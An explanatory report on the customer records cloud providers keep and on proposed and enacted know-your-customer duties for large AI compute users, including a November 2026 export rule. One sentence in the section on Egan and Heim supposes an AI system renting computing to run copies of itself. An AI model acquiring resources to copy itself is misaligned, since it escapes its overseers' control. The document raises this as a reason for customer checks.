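# What hyperscale cloud providers already know about their largest customers

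## Large cloud customers and the records their providers keep

A hyperscale cloud provider, or hyperscaler, is a company that rents out computing from very large data centres around the world. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle are the best-known examples. Their customers store files, run software and train AI models on machines that the provider owns, powers and repairs. A retailer might rent a few ordinary servers for its website, while an AI developer may spend months or years renting thousands of specialised chips, wired together to work on a single problem.

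Customers of the second kind have drawn attention from people who work on AI policy. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should make cloud companies find out who their largest AI customers are, much as banks must do with theirs. Finding out and verifying who a customer is, before and while serving it, is usually called know-your-customer, or KYC. Proposals for enhanced due diligence, which means deeper checks on higher-risk customers, would also cover matters such as ownership, purpose and funding. Providers already keep records on large customers so that they can sell to them, collect payment, obey sanctions and export law, and keep their systems running, so they may already have some of the information a new rule would require.

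### Two ways of becoming a customer

Most cloud customers open their accounts through a web form. AWS's standard customer agreement (2026) requires a valid email address and form of payment, and it takes effect when the customer clicks a button to accept it or starts using a service. Nobody at the provider has to speak to the customer, who pays by card and reads the help pages when something breaks.

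A large enterprise usually has its lawyers negotiate a contract, often promising to spend a minimum sum in return for a discount. It pays by invoice after using the machines, so the provider in effect lends it money for a few weeks. It has a named account team, typically an account manager and one or more engineers, so staff at the two organisations know each other. It also pays for a support plan; Google Cloud's *Compliance & Data Privacy Inquiry* page, for instance, lists Standard, Enhanced and Premium packages. Each of these arrangements leaves paperwork that a customer paying by card never generates.

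The two overlap in practice. A company can start by paying with a card and sign a contract later, and some of its teams may keep using accounts they opened themselves. AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) mentions that a customer may have several accounts if it has used several email addresses. A provider can therefore know one part of a company very well and have little more than a card number for another.

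### From first call to running cluster

Velden Materials, an invented company, builds AI models that predict how battery materials behave and plans to sell manufacturers access to the models. An Irish company signs its contracts, and a Singapore holding company with outside investors owns the Irish company. Velden wants 4,000 AI chips for two years.

A provider can have a record of a customer well before there is a contract. On a sales call, Velden's head of engineering explains what the company is building, when training should start and which other providers are bidding. The sales representative types this into a customer relationship management system, a database of contacts, meetings and expected deals. AWS names the software company Salesforce as its provider of this function in South Korea. Google Cloud's privacy notice for companies that Google has acquired lists contact details for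 a prospective customer's representatives and information about the potential engagement.

Velden wants to pay on invoice, so the finance department opens a credit file to decide whether to allow it. AWS receives credit history from credit bureaus and may use scoring methods to assess credit risk. Google Cloud runs checks before it extends credit to certain customers.

Meanwhile a compliance team, often part of the legal department, compares Velden's name and address with government lists of sanctioned or export-restricted parties. This check, called restricted-party screening, produces a short record of the names the team searched, the lists it used, the date, and any match.

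The legal department then files the signed contract, which identifies the Irish company and the person who signed for it, and sets the term and minimum spend. A cluster of 4,000 chips is too large to rent on demand, so the provider's capacity planners reserve machines in a particular data centre from a particular date, and the provider keeps a record of that reservation too.

Once the cluster is running, software logs which machines Velden has switched on, where they are and how long they run. The billing department turns this log into an invoice. If all 4,000 chips run around the clock for 30 days, Velden uses 2.88 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim point out that providers already bill in chip-hours and can convert them into a total number of computing operations, the quantity their proposed threshold would use.

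In the third week, Velden's training run keeps crashing. One of its engineers opens a support ticket, describes the job and attaches log files. The provider's support department keeps the whole exchange.

Department names vary between providers, and some of these jobs overlap. But Velden's details are now spread over half a dozen systems, and most people who manage one have no reason to open the others. This separation is partly deliberate. Google Cloud lets staff, contractors and agents access the records it calls Service Data only if they need them for their work.

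### Four classes of data

Cloud contracts and privacy notices sort information mainly by where it came from rather than by department. Four classes recur, though each provider has its own names for them.

*Account information* is what a customer supplies to open and run an account. AWS gives names, usernames, phone numbers, email addresses and billing information as examples. Its privacy notice lists more items a customer might supply, including tax numbers, government-issued identification and "corporate and financial information". Microsoft divides account information into administrator data, which is about the people who sign up for and manage the service, and payment data.

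*Usage records* come from the provider's own systems. In its service terms, AWS (2026) calls usage data that it can link to a particular account "Individualized Usage Data". An older AWS agreement, filed as an exhibit with the US securities regulator, includes a related category, "Service Attributes", which AWS could process for billing and support and to investigate fraud or abuse.

Providers also keep the names and labels that customers give to the machines they rent, and the rules customers set about who may use them. According to AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs*, these are not customer content. If Velden labels a group of machines "cathode-model-training", the label falls outside the promises that cover the model itself. AWS advises customers to keep confidential information out of such labels, presumably because some of them put it there.

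*Support data* is anything a customer tells or gives a provider when asking for help. Microsoft classes it as a subset of "professional services data" and lists text, sound, video, image files and software as examples of what customers send during troubleshooting. Support data can easily include material from the next class. Google Cloud asks customers to remove passwords and confidential business data from troubleshooting files before sending them.

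*Customer content* is the material a customer works on in the cloud. The AWS agreement's definition covers software, data, text, audio, video and images that the customer or its users transfer to AWS, and any computational results they derive from that material. Under that wording, Velden's training data, code and finished model are all customer content.

The providers' own terms line up roughly as follows.

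| Class | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account information | Account Information | Service Data (account information, payments and transactions) | Administrator data, payment data |
| Usage records | Individualized Usage Data | Service Data (settings, technical and operational details) | Aggregated usage within administrator data; service-generated data |
| Support data | Tickets, calls and chats, listed in the privacy notice | Service Data (direct communications) | Professional services data |
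| Customer content | Your Content | Customer Data | Customer data |

Sales notes and credit files have no obvious place in the scheme, because the privacy notices cover information about people, while much of what a provider knows about Velden concerns the company. The notices also list what a provider *may* collect across all its customers, so AWS's mention of government-issued identification does not mean that it has a passport scan for anyone at Velden.

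### What the provider may read

Providers' staff may routinely read account information and usage records, which they need to send bills and repair faults. Google Cloud says it reviews its Service Data manually and also uses automated tools to find patterns in it, for purposes that include billing, security and detecting fraud and abuse.

Support staff also read the data customers send them for support, but providers classify it differently. Google Cloud lists support communications alongside billing records. Microsoft groups professional services data with customer data in its data protection addendum, the part of the contract that says how it may handle data. It processes professional services data on the customer's documented instructions and for business operations.

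Under its standard agreement, AWS will not access or use customer content except as necessary to maintain or provide the services, or to comply with the law. On a page about privacy features, AWS describes a tighter practice. It bars its personnel from remote access to customer data, even for maintenance, unless the customer requests it or it is required by law or to prevent fraud and abuse. Under either text, an account manager could not open Velden's model just to see what it can do. The service terms do oblige customers to provide information related to their content when AWS reasonably requests it to verify compliance with the agreement, but AWS then receives the customer's own account of that content.

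Google Cloud keeps most types of Service Data for no more than 180 days, but it typically keeps payment records for at least five years and may keep other data longer for security, legal or business reasons. Someone who asks about Velden's cluster two years later will probably find the invoices, but the detailed technical logs may well be gone.

### Held, verified and reviewed

"The provider knows who its customer is" can mean at least three things, and arguments about due diligence tend to conflate them. A provider *holds* a fact if it appears anywhere in the provider's records. The provider has *verified* the fact if someone has checked it against a source outside the customer's control, such as a company register. The fact has been *reviewed* if it has reached someone whose job is to assess risk, in a form they can use. Any one of these can be true of a fact without the other two all being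 true.

If Velden's provider were AWS, its account would have an "Account Country". AWS takes this from the customer's tax registration if there is a valid one, and otherwise from the billing address or, in some cases, the country that issued the credit card. Velden supplies an Irish tax number, so its account country would be Ireland. If AWS checked the number with the tax authority, it would confirm that an Irish company is registered for tax, which is what it needs to know to charge the right tax. The check would not cover Velden's holding company in Singapore, so the account country does not show where Velden is controlled from.

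For other facts, providers have only the customer's word. The AWS service terms make customers responsible for the accuracy of what they enter at registration and when they ask for higher usage limits. Under the customer agreement, each customer also warrants that neither it nor anyone who owns or controls it is on a sanctions or restricted-party list. AWS can end the contract if this warranty is false, but the warranty is weak evidence about ownership because a customer with something to hide would also agree to it.

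When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI chips, even though they already measured how much computing each customer used. Some providers may have verified identities anyway, but one that did not could have recorded a customer's usage under a false name.

It is less clear how far that worry applies to a large customer. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors*, a 2023 draft by a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security, concluded that companies cannot quickly and accurately tell foreign users from domestic ones. But the committee was considering routine, highly automated online transactions and people who disguise their location. Velden has negotiated for weeks with the provider's staff, who have met its engineers and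 perhaps visited its office. The staff have good reason to believe that the company exists and works on batteries, but they could still have no document showing who controls the holding company, and more meetings will not provide one.

Review can fail even when the provider has an accurate written record of an important fact. Suppose Velden's engineer mentions in a later support ticket that the team has stopped working on batteries and is now training a model to design proteins. The support engineer reads this, fixes the crash and closes the ticket. No one else at the provider has seen the remark, and the compliance team may be working from only a name and an address. AWS does use customers' information to prevent fraud and abuse, and it employs outside firms to assess credit and compliance risks. But whether a remark in a support ticket would reach the people doing that work depends on whether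 someone has given the support engineer a reason to pass it on.

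## What proposed due diligence would ask about a high-compute customer

Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to identify their customers, monitor how they use their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on this system. US federal officials and California legislators have since drawn up their own lists of what a cloud provider should find out about a customer.

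### How banks do it

When a company opens a bank account, the bank collects its name, address and registration or tax number, and checks them against documents or independent databases. US banks must generally also identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who ultimately owns 25 percent or more of it and one person with a large part in running it, such as the chief executive. The bank then forms a view of what the account is for and how much money should normally pass through it, so that staff can recognise payments that do not fit.

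Enhanced due diligence goes further. Examples from the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, include finding out where the customer's money came from, asking the reasons for particular transactions, requiring a senior manager to approve the relationship, and updating customer information and reviewing transactions more often. If Velden's bank considered Velden high-risk, it might ask for the investment agreements behind the Singapore holding company and trace who was behind the investors. It might ask again if large payments began to arrive from somewhere unexpected.

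Some banks also hold accounts for foreign banks and handle payments for those banks' customers. For certain foreign banks, US rules require the bank holding the account to examine the foreign bank's anti-money-laundering controls, find out whether other foreign banks use the account, and identify the foreign bank's main owners if its shares are not publicly traded. A cloud provider is in a similar position when it rents chips to a company that resells computing.

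The comparison with banks fails here because a bank knows who sends and receives each payment, while a cloud provider mostly cannot see customer content and so depends more heavily on what the customer tells it.

### Three lists without legal force

In their October 2023 recommendation, Egan and Heim left it to the government to set the number of operations that would trigger checks. They wanted the threshold high enough to exempt most AI developers and expected officials to revise it as training became more efficient. Their recommendation did not cover the computing that companies use to run finished models for the public.

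Above the threshold, a provider would verify the customer's identity, gather further information, look for signs of fraud and keep records. It would report any customer that matched a high-risk profile drawn up by the government, and the government could then require the provider to refuse service. Egan and Heim also suggested that export rules bar companies on the Entity List, a US list of organisations subject to export restrictions, from renting computing above the threshold. They recommended that officials and companies work out the detailed requirements together.

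The proposed scheme would cover both American and foreign customers, because it addresses public safety in the United States as well as exports. According to a footnote, one unusual reason to confirm that a customer is a genuine legal entity is that an AI system might one day try to rent computing for its own use, such as running copies of itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, published its own proposal in January 2024. It covered only foreign customers of US cloud infrastructure providers but set no minimum size, so it would have applied to a student in Dublin renting one small server as well as to Velden.

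A provider would first have had to work out whether a customer or any of its beneficial owners was foreign. For a foreign company, it would then have collected:

- the company's name, the country whose law it was organised under, its principal place of business and the places from which it would use the service;
- the names of its beneficial owners;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the means and source of payment;
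- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The provider would have verified the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, and certified its own verification programme to the Commerce Department every year. Foreign resellers of its services would have needed similar programmes.

The proposal had a separate reporting rule for AI training. If a foreign customer used a provider's machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, the provider would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have identified the customer and described the training run, including the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the customer's cybersecurity practices.

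The proposal was based on two executive orders. Donald Trump issued the first in January 2021, the day before he left office, to make it harder for foreign hackers to hide behind US cloud accounts. Joe Biden issued the second, on AI, in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the presidential instruction for the report on AI training. The 2021 order appears to remain in force. BIS took comments on the proposal until 29 April 2024 and does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since, so it currently places no duties on anyone.

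In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill mainly about the developers of very large AI models. One section applied to operators of computing clusters, defined as sets of networked machines able to perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second. An operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model", which initially meant one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The capacity threshold applied to the whole cluster, so a customer renting only part of it could still have triggered the duties.

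Under the bill, the operator would have recorded the customer's identity, its business purpose, its means and source of payment, and the email and telephone details used to verify who it was. The operator would also have assessed whether the customer intended to train a covered model. Like the federal proposal, the bill would have required a log of IP addresses and access times, but it applied to both American and foreign customers. The operator would have kept its records for seven years and shown them to the state attorney general on request. It would also have needed a way to shut down the customer's machines promptly.

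Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them in risky settings, which had little to do with the cluster operators' duties. A year later, California enacted SB 53, a narrower law on frontier AI that omitted those duties.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The fourth list is part of an export-control rule already in force. In October 2023, BIS barred the export of advanced AI chips to other countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China or Macau. Such companies still appeared able to rent time on the chips in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that demand for the chips then rose in neighbouring countries, where data centres opened to serve Chinese customers remotely.

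The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on 15 November 2026. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI, under an executive order.) According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on publication on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS considers whether to change it.

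The rule requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country to have a licence if they know that the equipment is going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to or for a restricted company. TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's capacity as its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum across all the chips concerned, and 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to exceed the threshold.

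A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country in BIS's Country Group D:5. That group consists of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule applies wherever the office that signs the contract is located. Velden, whose parent is in Singapore, would not be restricted. If a company based in Shanghai bought the parent, Velden would become restricted even if its name, staff and contract stayed the same, and its 4,000 chips would put it well over the threshold.

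The rule adds together "linked data centres", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them, even if the links are only digital. An operator therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between such sites.

The words "to or for" also extend the rule beyond the customer that signs the contract. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule applies when an unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to such a company. A Chinese battery maker among Velden's buyers might therefore be enough to raise the question of whether the rule applies. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to comment on the threshold and how the rule adds up computing.

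An exception covers computing used only to run a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks products for an online shop. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the data centre provides and what diligence the supplier has done.

### Who has to check under the 2026 rule

The duty to check customers follows from the requirement that a party *know* where the hardware is going. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid knowledge by not asking. To show that it lacks knowledge, a chip or server supplier must be able to produce information about the foreign data centre's own customer checks. Those checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons located or headquartered in the restricted countries, according to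 a note to the rule quoted in National Law Review.

Suppose a server manufacturer is about to ship 1,000 servers to a data centre in Malaysia. It asks the operator which customers will use them and who owns those customers. If the operator refuses to answer or does not know, the manufacturer must treat that as a red flag. Unless it can resolve the red flag before shipping, the rule presumes that the manufacturer knows of a restricted use, so it needs a licence. The manufacturer's decision therefore depends on facts about companies it may have no dealings with.

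The operator has duties of its own after the servers arrive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that played no part in importing it. If an operator starts with permitted customers and later provides a restricted company with computing above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. A supplier that ships hardware without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

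The rule bases the licence requirement on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, while the due diligence also covers ownership and control. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the licence requirement more broadly, as covering companies located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled from the restricted countries. If a Chinese fund held a minority stake in Velden's parent, the checks should reveal it, although the stake might not by itself make Velden restricted. BIS wanted the checks to cover ownership and control so that companies could not escape the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

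### US hyperscalers' own sites

The same rule covers data centres that US hyperscalers operate abroad, and WilmerHale finds no exception for US-headquartered companies. If AWS sent chips to one of its European sites to serve a restricted company above the threshold, it would need a licence, just as a local operator would. In such a case, a hyperscaler can be both exporter and operator, so it would have to hold the customer information itself. When it buys servers from a manufacturer that ships them abroad, it should also expect the manufacturer to ask about its customer checks.

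The rule does not cover sites inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported and US export regulations use "transfer (in-country)" only for changes within a foreign country. National Law Review concludes that the rule's text does not cover computing rented from a US facility. A restricted company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement, though sanctions and other export rules might still stop it.

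Another part of the rule does treat US companies more favourably. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that they will end up with prohibited users. Recipients are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the US and the supplier reports to BIS every month. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) stresses that this exemption does not displace other export controls. A US hyperscaler could send chips to its own site in Singapore without the country licence but still need a separate licence because of a customer it planned to serve there.

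### Existing customers and open legal questions

A data centre that was already providing a restricted company with this much computing before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". A pending application would not meet that deadline.

Lawyers disagree with BIS, or are unsure, about several parts of this. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition these licences would lift. The transitional provision refers to "significant" computing without defining "significant", although BIS seems to have the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in mind. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. According to Katten, the preamble allows operators serving recommender systems to continue for 90 days and then requires a licence, which is hard to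 reconcile with the exception.

BIS also says that its 2023 rule already required a licence in some rental cases, for example where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's computing. It encourages companies that broke that rule to come forward. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, an operator may need to find out who owned and controlled its customers in 2024 or 2025, as well as who owns and controls them now.

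WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. The agency used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access to computing capacity but has not become law. A successful legal challenge could remove some of the diligence duties, but for now companies have to comply with them.

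### Twelve due diligence items

The four lists overlap enough to merge into twelve items. Egan and Heim start from banking and leave much of the detail to officials and companies, so the first column gives the bank practice they build on, except for the entry on compute, which comes from their own scheme. A dash means there is no separate requirement for that item, though other laws may still require it.

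| Item | Bank model | 2024 proposal | SB 1047 | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal name and registration | Yes, verified | Yes, verified | Identity | Needed to trace ownership |
| 2. Addresses | Yes, verified | Main place of business and places of use | — | Location of headquarters |
| 3. Contacts and access IP addresses | Contacts | Both | Both | — |
| 4. Directors and senior managers | At least one senior person | Only those with substantial control | — | Only as evidence of control |
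| 5. Beneficial owners | Yes, verified | Yes, verified | — | Owners or controllers in restricted countries |
| 6. Ultimate parent and its headquarters | As part of tracing owners | — | — | Yes; can decide whether a licence is needed |
| 7. Status on government lists | Yes | — | — | — |
| 8. Means of payment and source of funds | Source of funds for higher-risk customers | Means and source of payment | Means and source of payment | — |
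| 9. Purpose, including model training | Purpose of the account | Certain AI training runs | Business purpose and intent to train a covered model | Training or providing models for restricted companies |
| 10. Compute planned and used | Total operations (Egan and Heim) | Estimate for a reported training run | Whether enough to train a covered model | TPP provided to restricted companies |
| 11. End users behind the customer | For some foreign banks | Through resellers' own checks | — | Yes, including indirect access |
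| 12. Safety and security practices | Controls at some foreign banks | Cybersecurity of a reported training run | — | — |

The 2024 proposal and SB 1047 both refer to the "means and source of payment", which sounds like a bank's question about the source of funds but would require a provider to find out much less. Both give examples such as card numbers, bank account numbers and cryptocurrency wallets, which identify the account that paid the bill. A bank asking about the source of funds wants to know how the customer came by the money. If Velden paid from an Irish bank account, a provider could satisfy the two cloud lists with the account details and still not know which investor had supplied the money.

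Ownership raises a similar problem. The 2024 proposal defined a beneficial owner as an individual with at least 25 percent of a company or substantial control over it. The 2026 licence test depends on where the top company in the ownership chain has its headquarters. A company with thousands of small shareholders has a headquarters but may have no 25 percent owner. An individual investor can be a beneficial owner but is not a parent company. A provider that collected information for only one of these tests might therefore lack what it needs for the other.

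Some lists also require more information about purpose than others. Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have collected the identifying details of every foreign customer but reported only certain training runs. SB 1047 would have required the operator to ask about the customer's business purpose and judge whether the customer meant to train a covered model. Under the 2026 rule, the type of model matters less than the company that will receive it, unless the customer claims the exception for recommender systems.

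Item 12, the customer's own safety and security practices, is the least developed of the twelve because few of the lists cover it. The 2024 proposal would have covered cybersecurity, but only for the AI training runs that a provider had to report. SB 1047 placed most of its safety duties on developers, so the cluster operator did not have to inspect a customer's safety plan.

### Verification and continuing review

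A bank must verify a customer's identity when the account opens and monitor the account afterward. Egan and Heim apply both duties to compute providers. Their scheme requires identity verification, and its compute threshold works only if the provider keeps counting a customer's use after signup. They also want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government, since a developer could otherwise split a large training run among several clouds and stay under the threshold at each.

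The 2024 proposal relied mostly on verifying customers at the start. A provider could have done this with documents or other methods, such as comparing the customer's details with independent databases. The log of IP addresses would have given the provider a record to check later. The annual certification would have required it to review its own procedures, but not to investigate every customer again each year.

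If a customer repeatedly used enough computing to train a covered model, SB 1047 would have required the operator to validate the details it had collected and reassess the customer's intentions before each use. That might have caught Velden's switch from batteries to proteins if Velden had returned for a second large run, but it would have been less likely to catch a switch during the first.

The 2026 rule sets no fixed timetable for rechecking customers, but operators need to keep checking because a takeover or a new end user can turn a permitted use into one that requires a licence. The rule also leaves operators some freedom over how to check. Katten advises them to screen customers and beneficial owners, obtain written statements about use, including model training, and track the computing allocated to each group of related customers across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that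 forbid use or resale for restricted companies and allow the operator to audit the customer and suspend or terminate service.

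## Committed-spend contracts and usage bills

To send a bill, a provider has to know, at least roughly, four of the twelve items: the customer's legal name, its address, whom to contact, and how much computing it has used. For a large customer, most of this information is in the usage record behind each bill and in the committed-spend contract, in which the customer promises to spend a minimum amount over a set term in return for discounts or reserved capacity.

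Providers rarely publish these contracts. A few are public, usually without the prices, because US securities law sometimes requires a company to file an important contract with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### How a spending commitment works

Snap, the company behind Snapchat, signed a committed-spend contract with Google in January 2017. Google's *Order Form* and the attached licence agreement set a term of 60 months from the start of service. Snap promised to pay at least $400 million in each 12-month period, or $2 billion in all. It could defer up to 15 percent of one year's minimum ($60 million) to the next year, raising that year's minimum by the same amount. If Snap spent $300 million in a year and deferred nothing, Google would invoice it for the remaining $100 million.

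Nine days later Snap amended a similar agreement with AWS. According to Fortune (2017), Snap promised to spend $50 million in 2017, rising in steps to $350 million in 2021, for a total of $1 billion. Under this agreement too, Snap had to pay the difference if it fell short in any year. CIO Dive reported that Lyft, the ride-hailing company, agreed to spend at least $300 million with AWS between January 2019 and December 2021, and at least $80 million in each year. The yearly minimums add up to $240 million, so Lyft could choose when to spend the other $60 million.

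Microsoft's version is the Microsoft Azure Consumption Commitment, under which a customer promises to spend an agreed total on eligible Azure services by an end date.

Recent commitments for AI are much larger. Pinterest announced plans to commit $4 billion to AWS through 2031, its largest infrastructure commitment ever. The AI developer Anthropic has promised at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

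A contract's total value can overstate what a customer has to spend, so estimates of the customer's future computing use should also account for the termination clause. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns large AI data centres, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so at the full monthly rate Anthropic is never firmly committed to much more than $3.75 billion. Its commitments as a whole are harder to cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80 percent of this either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not the company used the computing.

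A sum of money also gives little idea of what the customer will rent. Snap's $400 million a year could go on storage, ordinary servers or AI chips. A reservation is more informative because it specifies the hardware. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, has filed its contracts with two of its largest customers. Its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI defines reserved instances as "the exclusive use of a specified amount and type of compute configuration". The amount and type go in a separate order form, which is therefore the better record of planned compute. Snap's agreement provided some of this detail by requiring a rolling three-month forecast of machine-hours for each region.

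Customers also add to their orders. In March 2025, CoreWeave announced a deal with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion (CoreWeave, 2025). *OpenAI expands CoreWeave tie-up with new $4 billion cloud deal* (Ludlow, 2025) reports that two months later OpenAI agreed to pay up to $4 billion more through 2029, so the first contract no longer showed the full commitment.

### What the contracts say about the customer

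The Google form that Snap signed has a section headed "Customer information - required", which contains Snap's full legal name, a street address in Venice, California, and the name of a corporate contact. The form names a technical contact elsewhere. The telephone fields for the corporate, billing and technical contacts all contain "na". Google was about to sell Snap $2 billion of computing and presumably had these numbers in other records, but a reviewer would not find them in the contract.

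The form has a field for a tax number, but only for customers outside the United States. It has no field for a company registration number or for the state or country where the customer is incorporated. Google's account manager had to enter a "Google Legal Customer ID", which suggests that Google kept a separate internal record of Snap as a legal entity.

CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI is similarly brief. It describes CoreWeave as a Delaware corporation, but identifies the customer only by the name "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and an address on Market Street in San Francisco. The address includes "PMB 97273", the US postal abbreviation for a private mailbox followed by its number. A mailbox is adequate for legal letters, but the 2024 proposal would have required a principal place of business, and the 2026 rule depends on where a company has its headquarters. CoreWeave surely knew where OpenAI's offices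 were, but it did not need to put that information in the contract.

The company that signs a contract may not be the one that uses the machines. Snap's agreement lets its affiliates use Google's services under Snap's account, and their use counts towards Snap's fees. The agreement does not list the affiliates, but defines them as any company that controls Snap, that Snap controls, or that has the same controlling owner, where control means more than 50 percent of the votes or shares. OpenAI's affiliates can place their own orders with CoreWeave, and an affiliate accepts the contract by using computing on demand. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta defines the "Customer" as Meta and all its affiliates together.

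This wording matters when a company changes hands. Suppose Velden's contract used Google's definition and a Shanghai company bought Velden's Singapore parent. The buyer and every company it controlled would become Velden's affiliates, and the affiliates clause would let Velden give them access to the cluster. Other clauses would still require Velden to obey export law. Google's agreement also requires written notice of a change of control, but allows 30 days after the event, so the new owners might have been using the cluster for weeks before Google learned of the sale.

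None of these three agreements has a field for the customer's shareholders, the source of its money or the models it plans to train. OpenAI is allowed to use CoreWeave's machines for its own and its affiliates' business operations, including services to their customers, which covers nearly anything an AI company might do. CoreWeave's press release was more specific, mentioning both training models and delivering them to users.

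### How far the provider verifies the company

The contracts rely heavily on the customer's word. Google and Snap each promise that they have the power to enter into the agreement. OpenAI promises that it has "accurately identified itself" and that, to its knowledge, it has given no inaccurate information about itself or its users. If such a promise proved false, the provider would have a legal claim, but that claim might be worth very little against a shell company with no assets.

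Providers have a strong commercial reason to check the name anyway. If Velden stopped paying, its provider would have to sue the Irish company that signed the contract, and discovering then that no such company existed would be expensive. Ireland's company register is public and takes a few minutes to search. A provider's lawyers probably search it, or ask for equivalent documents, before the provider signs a contract worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The filed agreements contain no record of such a search, though, so evidence of it would have to come from the lawyers' files.

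A search of that kind would verify item 1, the legal name and registration. It would be less useful for item 2, because a registered office can be the address of an accountant or a law firm. Visits to Velden's office might give the provider better evidence of where Velden works, but only if someone had recorded them.

Some providers have to determine a customer's location to decide which of their own companies will sell to it. Since June 2026, all AWS customers located in Mexico have contracted with its Mexican company. Customers in Taiwan contract with its Taiwanese company if they pay by invoice and have provided a Unified Business Number, which identifies a business to the Taiwanese authorities. AWS could compare that number with a public register. AWS goes by the customer's own location, so a Taiwanese subsidiary of a foreign group would still count as Taiwanese.

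The law requires more in some countries. In April 2022 CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, issued cyber-security directions that require data centres and cloud providers, among others, to keep customers' "validated" names, addresses and contact numbers. Providers must also record the dates of hire, the IP addresses a customer uses, its purpose in hiring the service and its "ownership pattern", and keep all of this for at least five years after the customer leaves.

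On paper, the directions cover items 1, 2 and 3 and touch on ownership and purpose. But the word "validated" applies to the name, address and contact numbers, not to the purpose or ownership pattern, and the directions prescribe no validation method. An Indian customer could truthfully give "software development" as its purpose and hold a cluster's worth of reservations. Still, the directions show that a hyperscaler can verify the basic identity of its customers, including small ones, across a whole national market.

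### What the usage record contains

Once Velden's cluster is running, the usage record replaces the contract as the main evidence for item 10. It lists the type of machine, how many are running, their region, and when each one starts and stops. The type of machine identifies the chip. For example, one of AWS's standard machines contains eight Nvidia H100 chips, so 500 of those machines would give Velden its 4,000 chips.

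The provider also knows how it has connected the machines. Thousands of chips can work on one training run only if they exchange results very quickly, so the provider places them close together on a special high-speed network. Its records therefore show whether 4,000 chips are in one building or scattered in small groups across a dozen cities.

Access logs are a separate record. When an engineer logs in to Velden's account, or a program sends it an instruction, the provider can log the username, the time and the IP address. This is close to what the 2024 proposal and SB 1047 would have required under item 3, though Google Cloud usually keeps these logs for 180 days, far less than SB 1047's seven years. The IP address can also mislead, because many companies route their staff through a shared gateway, so an engineer working in another country may appear to be in Dublin. A manufacturer that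 uses Velden's finished model connects to Velden's own software, whose logs are customer content, so the provider's access log covers the people who run the cluster much better than those who benefit from it.

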